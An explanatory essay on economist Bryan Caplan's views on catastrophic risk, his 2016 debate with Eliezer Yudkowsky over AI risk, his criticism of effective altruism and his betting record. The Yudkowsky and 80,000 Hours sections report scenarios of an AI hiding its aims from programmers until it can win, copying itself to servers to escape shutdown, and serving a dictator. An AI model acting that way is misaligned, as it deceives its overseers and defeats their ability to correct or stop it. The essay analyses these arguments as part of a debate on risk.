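# Bryan Caplan's bets on AI and his doubts about AI extinction risk

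## Caplan's work and "The Totalitarian Threat", to 2008

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, backs his public claims with bets. Several concern artificial intelligence, and he has taken the less dramatic side each time: that AI will not end the world by 2030, would not pass his exams, and will not transform the world economy by 2044. He also doubts that AI puts human survival at risk. His first published work on dangers of that scale was a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, which had little to do with machines. In it, he warned that people who rally the world against one catastrophe may bring on a worse one.

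Caplan has a first degree in economics from Berkeley and a doctorate from Princeton, which he finished in 1997, according to *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Caplan says he blogged at EconLog from 2005 to 2022. He then moved to Bet On It, a blog hosted by the Salem Center for Policy at the University of Texas at Austin.

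Two of Caplan's books bear on his views on AI. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argued that voters' mistakes do not cancel out, because most voters err in the same directions. For example, the public has a pessimistic bias, believing that the economy is doing worse, and will do worse, than the evidence supports. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), he argued that employers reward grades and diplomas mostly as signals of ability and willingness to conform, and much less for the skills students learned. His favourite evidence is the extra earnings that come from finishing a diploma or degree. In the studies he averaged, the last year of high school raises earnings about as much as the first three together, and the last year of college about twice as much as the first three. This is hard to explain if students earn more because of what they learned.

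Most of Caplan's opponents on AI come from the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent world tyranny would count even if everyone survived it. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the fear is that a capable enough system would pursue them even if humans resisted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who later argued and bet with Caplan, used to call it "Unfriendly AI", a term Caplan also uses. Many people who work on these dangers belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Part of the movement ranks AI risk among its top causes, and 80,000 Hours, which shares the movement's aims, has ranked AI first since 2016.

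### Why the regimes softened

Caplan's student essay *Totalitarianism* (Caplan 1994) traced the West's first totalitarian civilisation to medieval Christianity. A decade later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković invited him to contribute a chapter to a volume whose other authors were mostly natural scientists, writing on asteroids, nanotechnology and nuclear war. He announced the chapter on Econlib (2005), the site that hosts EconLog, and Oxford University Press published it three years later as *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008).

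Caplan identifies totalitarian government by its aim of remaking human beings, turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. The rulers of the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China killed over 100 million civilians between them. In Caplan's view, they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used the rest to pursue this aim. Because people do not want to change radically, the ruler must threaten them, and the threats are credible only if he carries them out on a massive scale. Some people could not comply even if they tried (an aristocrat, for example, cannot acquire proletarian parents), so the regime sends them to camps or murders them. Caplan borrows a standard list of totalitarian features from the historian Richard Pipes and sees them all as tools for remaking people. The features are an all-embracing official ideology, a single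 party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and the central question in Caplan's chapter is whether that was due to their nature or to luck. He admits that the evidence is thin, since the fall of the whole Soviet bloc counts as about one observation, but he thinks it points to luck. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war that his generals had been less eager than he was to fight.

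The Communists' problem was succession. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinists publish. The colleagues who removed him stopped public talk of the Party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the Party was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, then 54, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union disintegrated in 1991. China changed faster than the Soviet Union had. After Mao's death in 1976 and a brief power struggle, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm for themselves in all but name and loosened ideology's hold on daily life. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

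Caplan rejects the obvious explanation that these systems ended because they did not work. Communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He argues that the system ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve it, and that a more careful regime could have kept such people out of power. For example, the Politburo could have considered only hard-liners, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

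Caplan argues that the successors lost their faith mainly because they could see that people in the free world were richer and happier. News of this leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see it first-hand. A regime can shut the news out by becoming a hermit kingdom like North Korea or Communist Albania. But totalitarian states are bad at inventing things, and one that cannot borrow ideas from abroad falls behind, perhaps so far that foreigners can remove its government at little risk to themselves.

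In a world without free countries, a totalitarian government could stagnate safely because there would be nobody to fall behind. Its elites would also have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help the government, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than "avoid all change that might weaken us". A world split among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as durable. The main threat there would be secession, because one small new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

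Two successions are limited evidence for this. The same history could also mean that the men around Stalin and Mao relaxed the terror because it had threatened them too. Khrushchev readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the Party, which suggests that the elite had its own reasons for wanting the purges to end, whatever it knew about living standards in the West. Those reasons would still apply in a world state, so if they explain much of what happened in 1953 and 1976, a totalitarian world government would be less stable than Caplan supposes.

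### What could make one last

Caplan disagrees with Orwell about technology. Better surveillance would help the police catch dissidents, but he thinks it is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because dissidents never threatened these regimes' survival. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand of them a year was enough to keep a nation in fear. The threat comes from closet sceptics inside the party who say nothing until they are in charge. Caplan therefore worries about technologies that could detect or prevent such scepticism: brain scans that read loyalty, drugs that make people docile without making them less productive, genetic tests that keep independent minds out of the party and, at the extreme, state breeding of loyal citizens. Life extension would let regimes avoid succession altogether. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be ruling if they had stayed in peak condition.

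He concedes that fax machines and photocopiers had worked against Communist governments, and that drugs or genetic engineering might make a future tyranny less violent, since a docile population would want to do as the government asked. He does not want to ban any of these technologies, and writes that it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk of murder by the secret police in a thousand years. He recommends freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny for governments. Parents who could design their children, he argues, would want traits about as diverse as the parents are, while a government with the same power might well breed for conformity.

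Caplan saw world government as the political danger. He did not expect one soon, given the trend toward secession, but he thought the European Union proved that peoples with a long history of conflict can move perhaps halfway to a single regional government without conquest. Other regions might copy it, and the resulting blocs might merge. Environmental policy could also lead to world government. Campaigners who gave up on passing unanimous treaties one at a time could push for a global agency, and an agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

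"The Totalitarian Threat" mentions AI once, in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. He did not discuss AI as a means of holding power, though he spent pages on brain scans and genetic screening. In September 2008, a reviewer of the volume, Bayesian Investor, called Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk probably the most important in the book. The reviewer found its claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but thought its argument needed only some important first-mover advantage, an assumption Caplan had rejected in his footnote.

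### The numbers

Caplan writes that economists like to make people put probabilities on risks. He closes "The Totalitarian Threat" by estimating the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more.

| What happens in the meantime | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition: everything he knows | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
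| The same technology comes with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's estimate varies by a factor of about three depending on control over the technology, and by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries. The lower figure in the second comparison is low almost by definition, because a planet with as many independent countries as today's has no world government. The more informative figure is the 25% chance he gives a single world state of becoming totalitarian and staying so for a millennium.

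Caplan's figures are hard to reconcile with the preceding section of his text, where he says that world government seems "likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If a one-country future carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, he can give such a future a probability of at most 20% (5 ÷ 25), even if every other future is perfectly safe. If "likely" means better than even, the overall risk should be above 12%. He may have meant a looser union whose members remain independent on paper, but he doesn't say so.

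Probably none of this would trouble Caplan much. He presents the numbers as judgments, without a formula, and argues that explicit probabilities clarify a debate and force people to revise their estimates when news arrives, which seems right. But there has never been a world state, so there is no base rate for how often one turns totalitarian, and a reader could put the first number at 1% or 15% without contradicting any evidence in the chapter.

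### Alarm as a danger

Caplan observes that totalitarian movements have all held that the status quo is terribly wrong and that people must change it by any means necessary. He argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement comes to believe in a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. His example is extreme pessimism about the environment as a rationale for "Green totalitarianism", but he extends the point to every other catastrophe in the book. He warns that overblown doomsday worries could become the case for world government, and that those who want to unite the world against some threat should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

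Caplan's argument depends heavily on the word "overblown". He grants that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. When he quoted the passage on Econlib in August 2008, he started just after that concession. But he argues that, historically, few problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time. In his example, countries that "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved.

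The generalisation may well hold for poverty, but it is weaker support for inaction on extinction risks. A country that waits too long to address poverty can still change its policy, whereas extinction would leave no one to change course or record the mistake. Some dangers also cross borders, unlike domestic poverty. In the foreword to the same volume, the cosmologist Martin Rees says that the answer to climate change "requires coordinated action by all major nations", since carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Caplan could reply that countries can coordinate without a shared government, just as he says they can integrate economically without integrating politically. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same argument and adds that people harmed by a world government could not leave it. Caplan is an adjunct scholar at Cato.

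Bostrom had raised a harder objection in correspondence, that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the trouble would come later, when it decayed and no free country remained as a safety valve. Readers of the 2005 post argued about the same question. Herb Kahler wanted a planned world constitution with balanced powers because he thought some world order was coming anyway. Another reader, James, replied that governments already disregard constitutions readily, even though their subjects can still go elsewhere. Neither offered much evidence, and evidence on this question seems hard to find.

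The warning applies most strongly to sweeping powers and hardly at all to cheap precautions. A commenter on the 2008 post noted that asteroid watchers were asking for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers. Commenting on the review, Bayesian Investor sensibly concluded that because would-be totalitarians have a motive to exaggerate threats, the threat should be assessed accurately.

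Caplan himself wrote in 2008 that the book "failed to scare me", and that of all the dangers it covered only nuclear war gave him pause. He still thought the research was worth funding. He reasoned that a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people means 7,000 expected deaths, or $70 billion at $10 million a life, so a chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing the risk is worth $70,000. But he thought no sensible person would worry about such odds. A commenter called steven replied that death by AI looked orders of magnitude more likely than death by air travel, and that extinction would also cut off a future that might run to billions of years. Caplan's calculation leaves out that future, which people who work on existential risk usually treat as central.

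His libertarian politics have also drawn suspicion. Commenting on Wiblin (2023), *I'm interviewing Bryan Caplan. What should I ask him?*, Devin Kalish complained that on a huge range of issues, including existential risk, Caplan holds the plausibly defensible view most convenient to anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets could replace the state. The chapter fits this pattern, since its remedies are limits on government and competition between governments. That is a reason to check his argument closely, but not to think it false.

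### Later writers and the AI dictator

The chapter became a standard reference for a small literature. An early version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* relied heavily on it. "Stable totalitarianism" means a totalitarian order, probably worldwide, that lasts for centuries because nothing inside or outside can end it. The profile put the risk "much lower" than Caplan's 5%, reasoning that most long-lasting tyrannies would not last forever. But Caplan's figure was for a thousand years or more, so part of the disagreement is about what to count. The profile also attributed to him a worry about surveillance that he had largely dismissed. It disagreed with him about world government, judging that some increase in global cooperation was probably worth the danger.

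Caplan's thousand-year state might not be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the same profile quotes, counts an enforced dystopia as one only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. A tyranny that ended and left that potential intact would be "a dark age in our story". Caplan has wavered on how bad lasting totalitarianism would be. In 2008 he suggested that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction. Ten years later he told Wiblin and Harris that a regime of 1,000 or 10,000 years was "not bad" compared with extinction, though still a pretty bad outcome.

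Clare (2024) rewrote the profile around AI. AI might give one state the military edge to dominate its rivals and the means to crush resistance at home. It might also solve the problem of succession, because a dictator could hand the army and the police to an AI system with orders to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Engineers could keep those goals constant with error-correcting software, multiple copies and new hardware. This fits Caplan's scheme better than anything he listed himself. He saw officials who stop believing as the weak point of totalitarian rule, and a state that replaced its officials with AI systems that reliably followed orders would have few such people left. In one of Clare's scenarios, there is no world government, and a totalitarian regime entrenches its rule in a single large country while other countries remain free.

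80,000 Hours puts the chance of all this over roughly the next century at about 0.3%, multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries and a 5% chance of success. Caplan's 5% spread over ten centuries averages 0.5% a century, but the similarity is little reason to trust either estimate. Althaus, a researcher on long-term risks, replied to an earlier version of the article that put the chance of indefinite control of the world at 1 in 30,000, about a hundredth of the present figure. He thought that too low as a guide to the danger, because a regime could control a sizeable part of humanity's future without controlling all of it. He also doubted Clare's assumption that other countries would resist, since autocracies often cooperate. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article after feedback.

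Interest has since moved from totalitarian states to anyone who might control the best systems. 80,000 Hours gives its highest priority rating to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) and lists stable totalitarianism only as an "emerging challenge". Hadshar describes how a company or government that automated AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors, because each generation of systems would speed up work on the next. This would weaken the argument in Caplan's footnote, since the leader could extend its lead each month even if news of a breakthrough spread in a day. She grants that the feedback may turn out weak, in which case competitors would catch up much as Caplan expected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is closer to his original worry. It argues that a global government without rivals could use AI to lock in its constitution and last for an extremely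 long time.

All these scenarios require the machines to stay loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Such states govern by threat, and nobody can frighten an autonomous program into confessing or complying. They would also face growing numbers of citizens whom AI had put out of work. The argument holds only to the extent that AI proves hard to align, so a dictator's prospects depend on the same technical problem as everyone else's. Hadshar notes that people who want to seize power might avoid using AI for fear that it would turn on them.

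## The argument with Yudkowsky and the dispute over priorities, from 2016

In a March 2016 post on Econlib, Caplan challenged alarm about the future in general. He listed five forces that had improved human life "so far" and said a morbid person could imagine a catastrophe arising from each. Industrialisation had lifted people out of near-universal poverty but might lead to environmental collapse or global totalitarianism. Population growth had supplied more people to think up new ideas but might cause mass famine. Computers had made life richer and more entertaining, but an AI might turn on humanity. Nuclear physics had provided cheap, clean energy but might lead to nuclear war. Immigration had taken hundreds of millions of people out of poverty but might ruin rich countries' institutions. Caplan thought most people pick a few of these catastrophes to fear on ideological grounds and dismiss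 the rest as silly.

Caplan proposed thinking like "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, who start from the base rate. He argued that disasters must be very rare or humanity would not have got this far. He would then ask how long the feared force had operated without causing disaster, and how long people had been predicting one. If they began in 1750 and are still waiting, he thought, their predictions are better evidence of their fearfulness than of the danger. He offered to bet anyone who feared all the catastrophes, and asked anyone who feared only one or two to explain why they ignored the others.

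A commenter called Koenfucius pointed out that until recently nobody had the means to wipe out humanity, so most of its supposed escapes had involved no luck. The objection is especially strong for AI because the machines people feared did not exist in 2016, and decades of useful computers were weak evidence about how those machines would behave.

Caplan himself had been selectively morbid in 2008, when he put the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 5% over a thousand years. That estimate is consistent with his later post, since it still makes such a tyranny a rare event. But he based it on reasoning about a world without free countries, not on a base rate. He had therefore already accepted that an argument about causes can justify fearing something that has never happened, which is how Yudkowsky defended his own fear.

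### Yudkowsky's case

Caplan published Yudkowsky's reply on 29 March. It consisted mainly of four statements, and Yudkowsky wanted to know which of them Caplan denied.

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable mind could pursue almost any goal, even a pointless one. Yudkowsky also rejects moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who understands what is right will want to do it. If he is right, greater intelligence alone would not make a machine kind.

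Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could turn the atoms in people's bodies into paperclips without hating people. More resources, better technology and a better mind would help it, as they would with almost any other goal. It would also have reason to convince its programmers that it was friendly, and to hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of winning.

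Yudkowsky's third statement was that AI might gain capability very rapidly, end up far more capable than people, or both. He concluded from the three statements that misaligned AI is a critical problem, because it would not automatically be nice, would do harm by default, and would have a way to acquire great power.

He gave further reasons to think that ordinary care would not solve it. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on much stronger ones, just as bridge-building practices would not keep a rocket from exploding. Engineers cannot retrieve a probe on its way to Neptune if its antenna fails, and they would be similarly unable to fix a superhuman AI with a faulty correction mechanism. As in cryptography, something intelligent might be searching for holes in the safety measures. He saw little effort to prepare for these problems, because companies could make their current products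 work without solving them.

Yudkowsky accepted that technology had been good for people for a long time. But if telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for Earth, he argued, nobody would expect the law of gravity to fail so that living standards could keep rising. He called the record of progress a surface generalisation and gravity a deeper one, which should take precedence when the two conflict. He answered the charge of selective morbidity in the same way, saying that his causal model of AI made catastrophe the default, while immigration could destroy humanity's future only if he was wrong about it in some very surprising way.

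The principle seems right, and Caplan had relied on something like it in 2008. How far it supports Yudkowsky depends on how good his causal model is. Astronomers can calculate an orbit from a theory of gravity they have tested for centuries, but nobody in 2016 had observed a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky admitted that many people's understanding of such systems was not as crisp as astronomers' understanding of orbits, and should not feel as crisp. A plausible but untested model can justify putting the danger well above the base rate, but not with the confidence astronomers have in their predictions.

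### What Caplan granted and denied

Caplan answered within a day. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the statement on orthogonality too full of jargon to be sure about. He replied only "Agree" to the whole statement on instrumental convergence, including the parts about paperclips and deception.

Caplan disagreed about rapid gains, "at least in spirit". He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky over "foom", a very fast leap by an AI to overwhelming ability. He wrote that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in American cities within that time, and AI has advanced much faster overall than he expected, as he conceded after GPT-4 did well on his exams. But the progress has come from several companies whose systems remain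 fairly close in ability. This is some evidence against one system leaving all the others behind, although it does not rule out a later leap.

Caplan also complained that almost anything is a "possibility", and wanted a probability with a time frame. Yudkowsky, in the first comment under the post, agreed that only probabilities matter but said that nobody could know the year. Judging by his own plans, he seemed to be working with a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. He did make one falsifiable prediction, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AI could pass for human in an hour's conversation that tested every ability a conversation can test. Today's systems can talk for an hour about nearly anything, but it is less clear whether any could fool a determined expert across the whole range of abilities, which would mean the two years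 have begun.

Caplan argued that the conclusion did not follow, because no creature is automatically nice, and humanity certainly isn't. He said Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible too, but only because "many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". Those AIs scared him no more than the governments already did. Given the history of human error and passion in nuclear politics, a greater role for AI made him slightly less worried.

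Caplan was right that orthogonality shows bad goals are possible without showing they are likely. But he had also accepted instrumental convergence, which goes much of the way toward showing that danger is likely, because it implies that many harmless-looking goals become dangerous in a powerful enough system. A commenter called John pointed out that programmers could then create a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. Another, roystgnr, added that every large program ever written has had bugs.

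A reader called entirelyuseless, commenting on Yudkowsky's reply, made a more consistent sceptical case. The reader argued that AIs that people build and raise in a human world will not pursue a single goal as Yudkowsky imagines, so neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence would matter in practice. The reader also thought that the kind of rapid progress Yudkowsky described soon peters out. Caplan could have made the same argument about goals, but he had already given it up.

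Yudkowsky asked him which of three things he believed:

- A paperclip maximiser would not be dangerous even if it were smarter than people.
- One of about human intelligence would not be dangerous, and they would not become much smarter than that.
- AIs with such goals were improbable unless governments created them on purpose.

Caplan did not reply in the thread. His doubts about foom suggest the second answer, and his remarks on governments suggest the third. The difference matters because the second fails if AI keeps improving, while the third depends on whether engineers can give a machine the goals they intend. He had not responded to Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking this would be hard.

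Another commenter, mjgeddes, gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. The method is crude, but 6% is higher than the probability Caplan had given to the tyranny he wrote a chapter about.

### Machines and their makers

Caplan's later statements fit the third answer best. When Vox asked 17 experts about the risks of AI in 2017, he said AI was "no more scary than the human beings behind it". He argued that people design AI for their own purposes, much as they bred farm animals and pets. He found AI in North Korean hands scary in the same way as North Korean long-range missiles. He called scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid".

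The economist Scott Sumner replied on Econlib on 14 March 2017. He asked how bad the people behind the machines might be, rather than whether the machines would rebel. Even North Korea's leaders fear retaliation, he argued, but a future Unabomber willing to die to save nature by getting rid of mankind would not. Sumner also took the split among intelligent people as a bad sign. When economists divide like that, he wrote, they don't know enough to say who is right. A commenter objected that none of the worried experts he had named, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had worked extensively on AI. Sumner answered that he would expect people in the field to be unworried even if there were hidden dangers.

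Caplan came closest to answering Sumner's point in a late 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked whether AI could guide ten biology graduate students through designing an extremely deadly virus. Caplan thought it might double the risk, but from such a low level that he would not be very worried. The students would still need a laboratory and materials, for which good advice is a poor substitute. Wiblin replied that a job that now takes 1,000 biologists might soon take 100, and eventually a small group of "weirdo motivated people". If Wiblin is right about the numbers, Caplan's comparison with missiles fails, because no small group can build missiles.

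Caplan was firmer about AIs having independent goals that their makers could not edit, and put the chance of this by 2060 at under 1%. He said that people want machines they can control, and that in all their time breeding dogs they "have not bred the dog that turns on its master". If a machine misbehaved, he argued, someone could switch it off. Wiblin objected that an AI might spread copies of itself to servers worldwide. Caplan answered that AI would help the defenders too, and that he had no strong view about which side would improve faster. But he said he would worry quite a bit more if such machines existed and had found a way to disable the switch.

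Caplan's appeal to a kill switch is hard to reconcile with what he granted in 2016. He had agreed that an AI with the wrong goal would act friendly until it was confident of winning, and a kill switch doesn't help if people see no reason to press it. His estimate of under 1% also rests on what people want to build, but Yudkowsky was worried that they might build something else by mistake. Wiblin didn't press either point because he had set misalignment aside as too technical for the conversation.

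### What effective altruists should do

In *The Good Group*, Caplan (2022) called effective altruist clubs his favourite student groups and praised their members' knowledge, curiosity and willingness to hear views that would shock a normal audience. But he has said little directly about how the movement should rank its causes.

Caplan himself has urged effective altruists to take up open borders. He made the case to the effective altruism club at Vanderbilt University in a talk he posted on Bet On It as *Open Borders as Ultra-Effective Altruism*. He argued that people who move to where they are more productive raise the output of the whole world, so the good they do comes at a cost of "less than zero". His slides give the example of a Haitian who earns $5 a day at home and could easily earn $75 in Miami. A reader objected that the only route to open borders is political, and that effective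 altruists cannot estimate what a given amount of lobbying would achieve. Caplan's figures show how large the gains could be, but not how likely lobbying is to bring them about. People who work on AI risk face much the same difficulty, because the stakes are very high and they have no good way to measure how much their efforts help.

In the 2023 interview, Caplan said in passing that people should direct all their altruistic energy to the most important problem, "whether it's deworming or bed nets or whatever you have". He was discussing why people shouldn't read the news, so these examples are weak evidence of how he ranks causes.

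Caplan was blunter in his September 2026 essay "EA: The Good, the Bad, and the Buggy". Veit (2026) quotes its main charge in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*. Caplan again praised effective altruists as cheerful and smart, but called them "sadly short on common sense" and prone to groupthink and paranoia. He wrote that many of them had basically lost interest in charity proven to save lives at low cost and become obsessed with AI risk. He thought AI was so promising that the harm from their efforts to curtail it would probably outweigh all the good they had done through deworming, malaria prevention and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people.

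The next month, the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, defended it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. Singer (2026) writes that effective altruists have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. That is a running total, so it doesn't show whether interest has fallen lately, and Caplan may be right that for many members it has. But it gives an idea of how much harm the work on AI would have to do to cancel out the good done by the movement's other work.

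At $10 million a life, the value Caplan used in 2008, 340,000 lives are worth $3.4 trillion, or about 3% of the world's annual output. Slowing a very useful technology could plausibly cost that much, even if AI never transforms the economy, as Caplan has bet it won't. But 340,000 is only about one in 24,000 of the people now alive. If the same efforts reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 24,000, they would save more lives in expectation than the movement's charities have, without counting future generations. So Caplan's verdict on the movement depends on his low estimate of the risk, and common sense doesn't help much in judging whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

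The best reply to the charge of paranoia comes from Dylan Matthews, who once made a similar charge. Matthews, then a journalist, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. The people he met at the conference included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who went on to shape the character of its model Claude. Their careers also complicate Caplan's accounting, since people in or near the movement have helped to build AI as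 well as to restrain it.

Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. In 2024, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which many people thought was wild. By the time Matthews wrote, the year's total was on track to reach $650–700 billion. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two other forecasters from the same circles, predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately. Their main error was to underestimate how much AI companies would earn.

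Matthews now works for a large funder of the movement, and he chose examples of people who turned out to be right, though he mentions one group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculations went badly wrong. He doesn't claim that events have confirmed the fears of extinction, and he still doubts predictions of 30% annual growth. The record he describes is about how fast AI would improve and how much it would matter, so it is good evidence on the statement Caplan rejected most firmly in 2016 but much weaker evidence on whether capable systems will turn against people.

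Caplan would probably answer that people who predict the end of humanity have never been right, as he told 80,000 Hours. But nobody could have observed a different result, because if one of them had been right, no one would be left to observe it. Caplan conceded in the same interview that one could get a much higher number by starting from the average death toll of new technologies that people can turn into weapons. He still insisted that some base rates are better than others, and that anyone who denies this cannot learn from experience. That seems fair, and it is also a reason to give weight to the forecasters who saw AI's progress coming.

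## Caplan's betting record and his end-of-the-world bets, 2007 to 2026

Caplan wants people to judge forecasters by their betting records, and he has kept his own since 2007. In *Bet On It*, the post that launched the blog, Caplan (2022) argued that a bet forces two people to turn vague words into a precise statement and find out how far they really disagree about it. He added that, over the years, the results help readers decide whom to trust. He had won all 23 of his settled bets by then and admitted that this second argument could look self-serving, but he said he had defended it long before he had a record to brag about.

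He also wrote a Bettor's Oath, which the forecasting site Metaculus reprints. Those who take it promise to avoid idle talk: "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." They also promise to weigh their words as if other oath-takers were listening, even when nobody is there to challenge them. On Econlib (2013), a reader quoted Caplan's view that someone who loses a bet has "far more honor" than the many people who only talk. Another reader, Daublin, explained that few famous people would join Caplan because, like heavyweight champions, they have little to gain from another fight and a lot to lose.

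The economist Tyler Cowen, who had lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment, objected that betting puts the winner in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of the conversation. Caplan replied that nobody has time to hear out every pundit, so ranking them by accuracy is vital.

### Twenty-three wins

Caplan had won 14 bets out of 14 by June 2017, 20 out of 20 by January 2020, and 23 out of 23 by 2022, which seems to be his latest published count. Metaculus later described the streak as unbroken "for now".

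Caplan conceded on Econlib in 2017 that a single bet proves little, since the winner may have been lucky. He compared a bet to one tennis match and a betting record to a tennis ranking. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments: "Bryan wins a lot of bets. It means something important." Unlike a tennis player, however, Caplan can choose his opponents.

Scott Sumner assessed the record on Econlib in 2020. He thought Caplan's average bet was close to even odds, and the chance of winning 20 even bets in a row is about one in a million. But Sumner would have taken the same side in most of them and expected Caplan to win about 16. If that means an 80% chance on each bet, the chance of winning all 20 is only about 1%. At 95% each, it is 36%. So Caplan was probably partly lucky and partly able to find safer bets than Sumner thought. Sumner identified a few that Caplan could easily have lost, such as his 2008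 bet that gasoline prices would fall sharply over the next ten years. He thought the fracking boom might have helped Caplan win that bet.

A count of wins also leaves out the odds. In the first bet listed in *My Complete Bet Inventory*, Caplan bet $200 against another man's $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president. He needed a 99.5% chance of winning to break even on average. He won the dollar, and the bet counts as much in the tally as any other.

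In 2016, Sumner had offered a simpler explanation, that Caplan almost always takes the consensus view, meaning the view a betting market would reflect if one existed. In "Why I Win", Caplan (2016) answered that consensus views on interesting questions tend to be "innumerate and paranoid", and that when no betting market exists, Sumner's explanation doesn't show how Caplan guesses what its price would be. Caplan credited his success to two habits. He starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction. Before betting Cowen on unemployment, for example, he looked at all the figures since 1948 and assumed the future would resemble the past. He also watches for people who take their own hyperbole literally, and rushes to offer them a bet.

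The two explanations are more alike than Caplan suggests. A sensible market would probably start from long-run averages too, and someone who looks for hyperbole will find opponents who are likely to be wrong. One reader, brad, thought Caplan baits people who have said something ridiculous and cannot back down without losing face. But the statistician Andrew Gelman, in Statistical Modeling's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, credits Caplan with good judgment about which bets to take and says that even 21 wins out of 23 would be impressive. A reader of Gelman's pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he has turned down.

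The record is good evidence that Caplan can spot an overconfident prediction. It is weaker evidence of what he knows about any one field. A reader called Andrew_FL noted that 14 wins on a single subject would be much more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects. Caplan's method also relies on averaging past outcomes, as he can with the long histories of unemployment and gasoline prices, and there are no past outcomes for machines more capable than people. Another reader, Chip Smith, suggested that if Caplan ever started losing, it could be an early sign of "serious unraveling".

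### The EU bet and the climate bet

In 2008, Caplan read a passage in which the writer Mark Steyn called it "rather cautious" to predict that the European Union would collapse by 2020. He bet Steyn $100 at even odds that no member country with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before January 1, 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016, Steyn declared victory, and several friends advised Caplan to concede. He refused because the referendum was only advisory and he had written "officially withdraws" into the terms to allow for delays.

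Britain left the EU on January 31, 2020, 30 days after the bet's deadline. In Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), Caplan admits he "clearly got lucky" and says he spent far too much of the previous two years wondering whether he could save his perfect record.

Some readers called the bet a draw in spirit, since the EU's second-largest economy was leaving. A reader of Bet On It argued that a loss would have been a technicality, because the real dispute was whether the EU was about to collapse, and it wasn't. That seems right, but it also means that Caplan's streak would have ended if the British Parliament had moved slightly faster, even though he would have been no more wrong about the EU.

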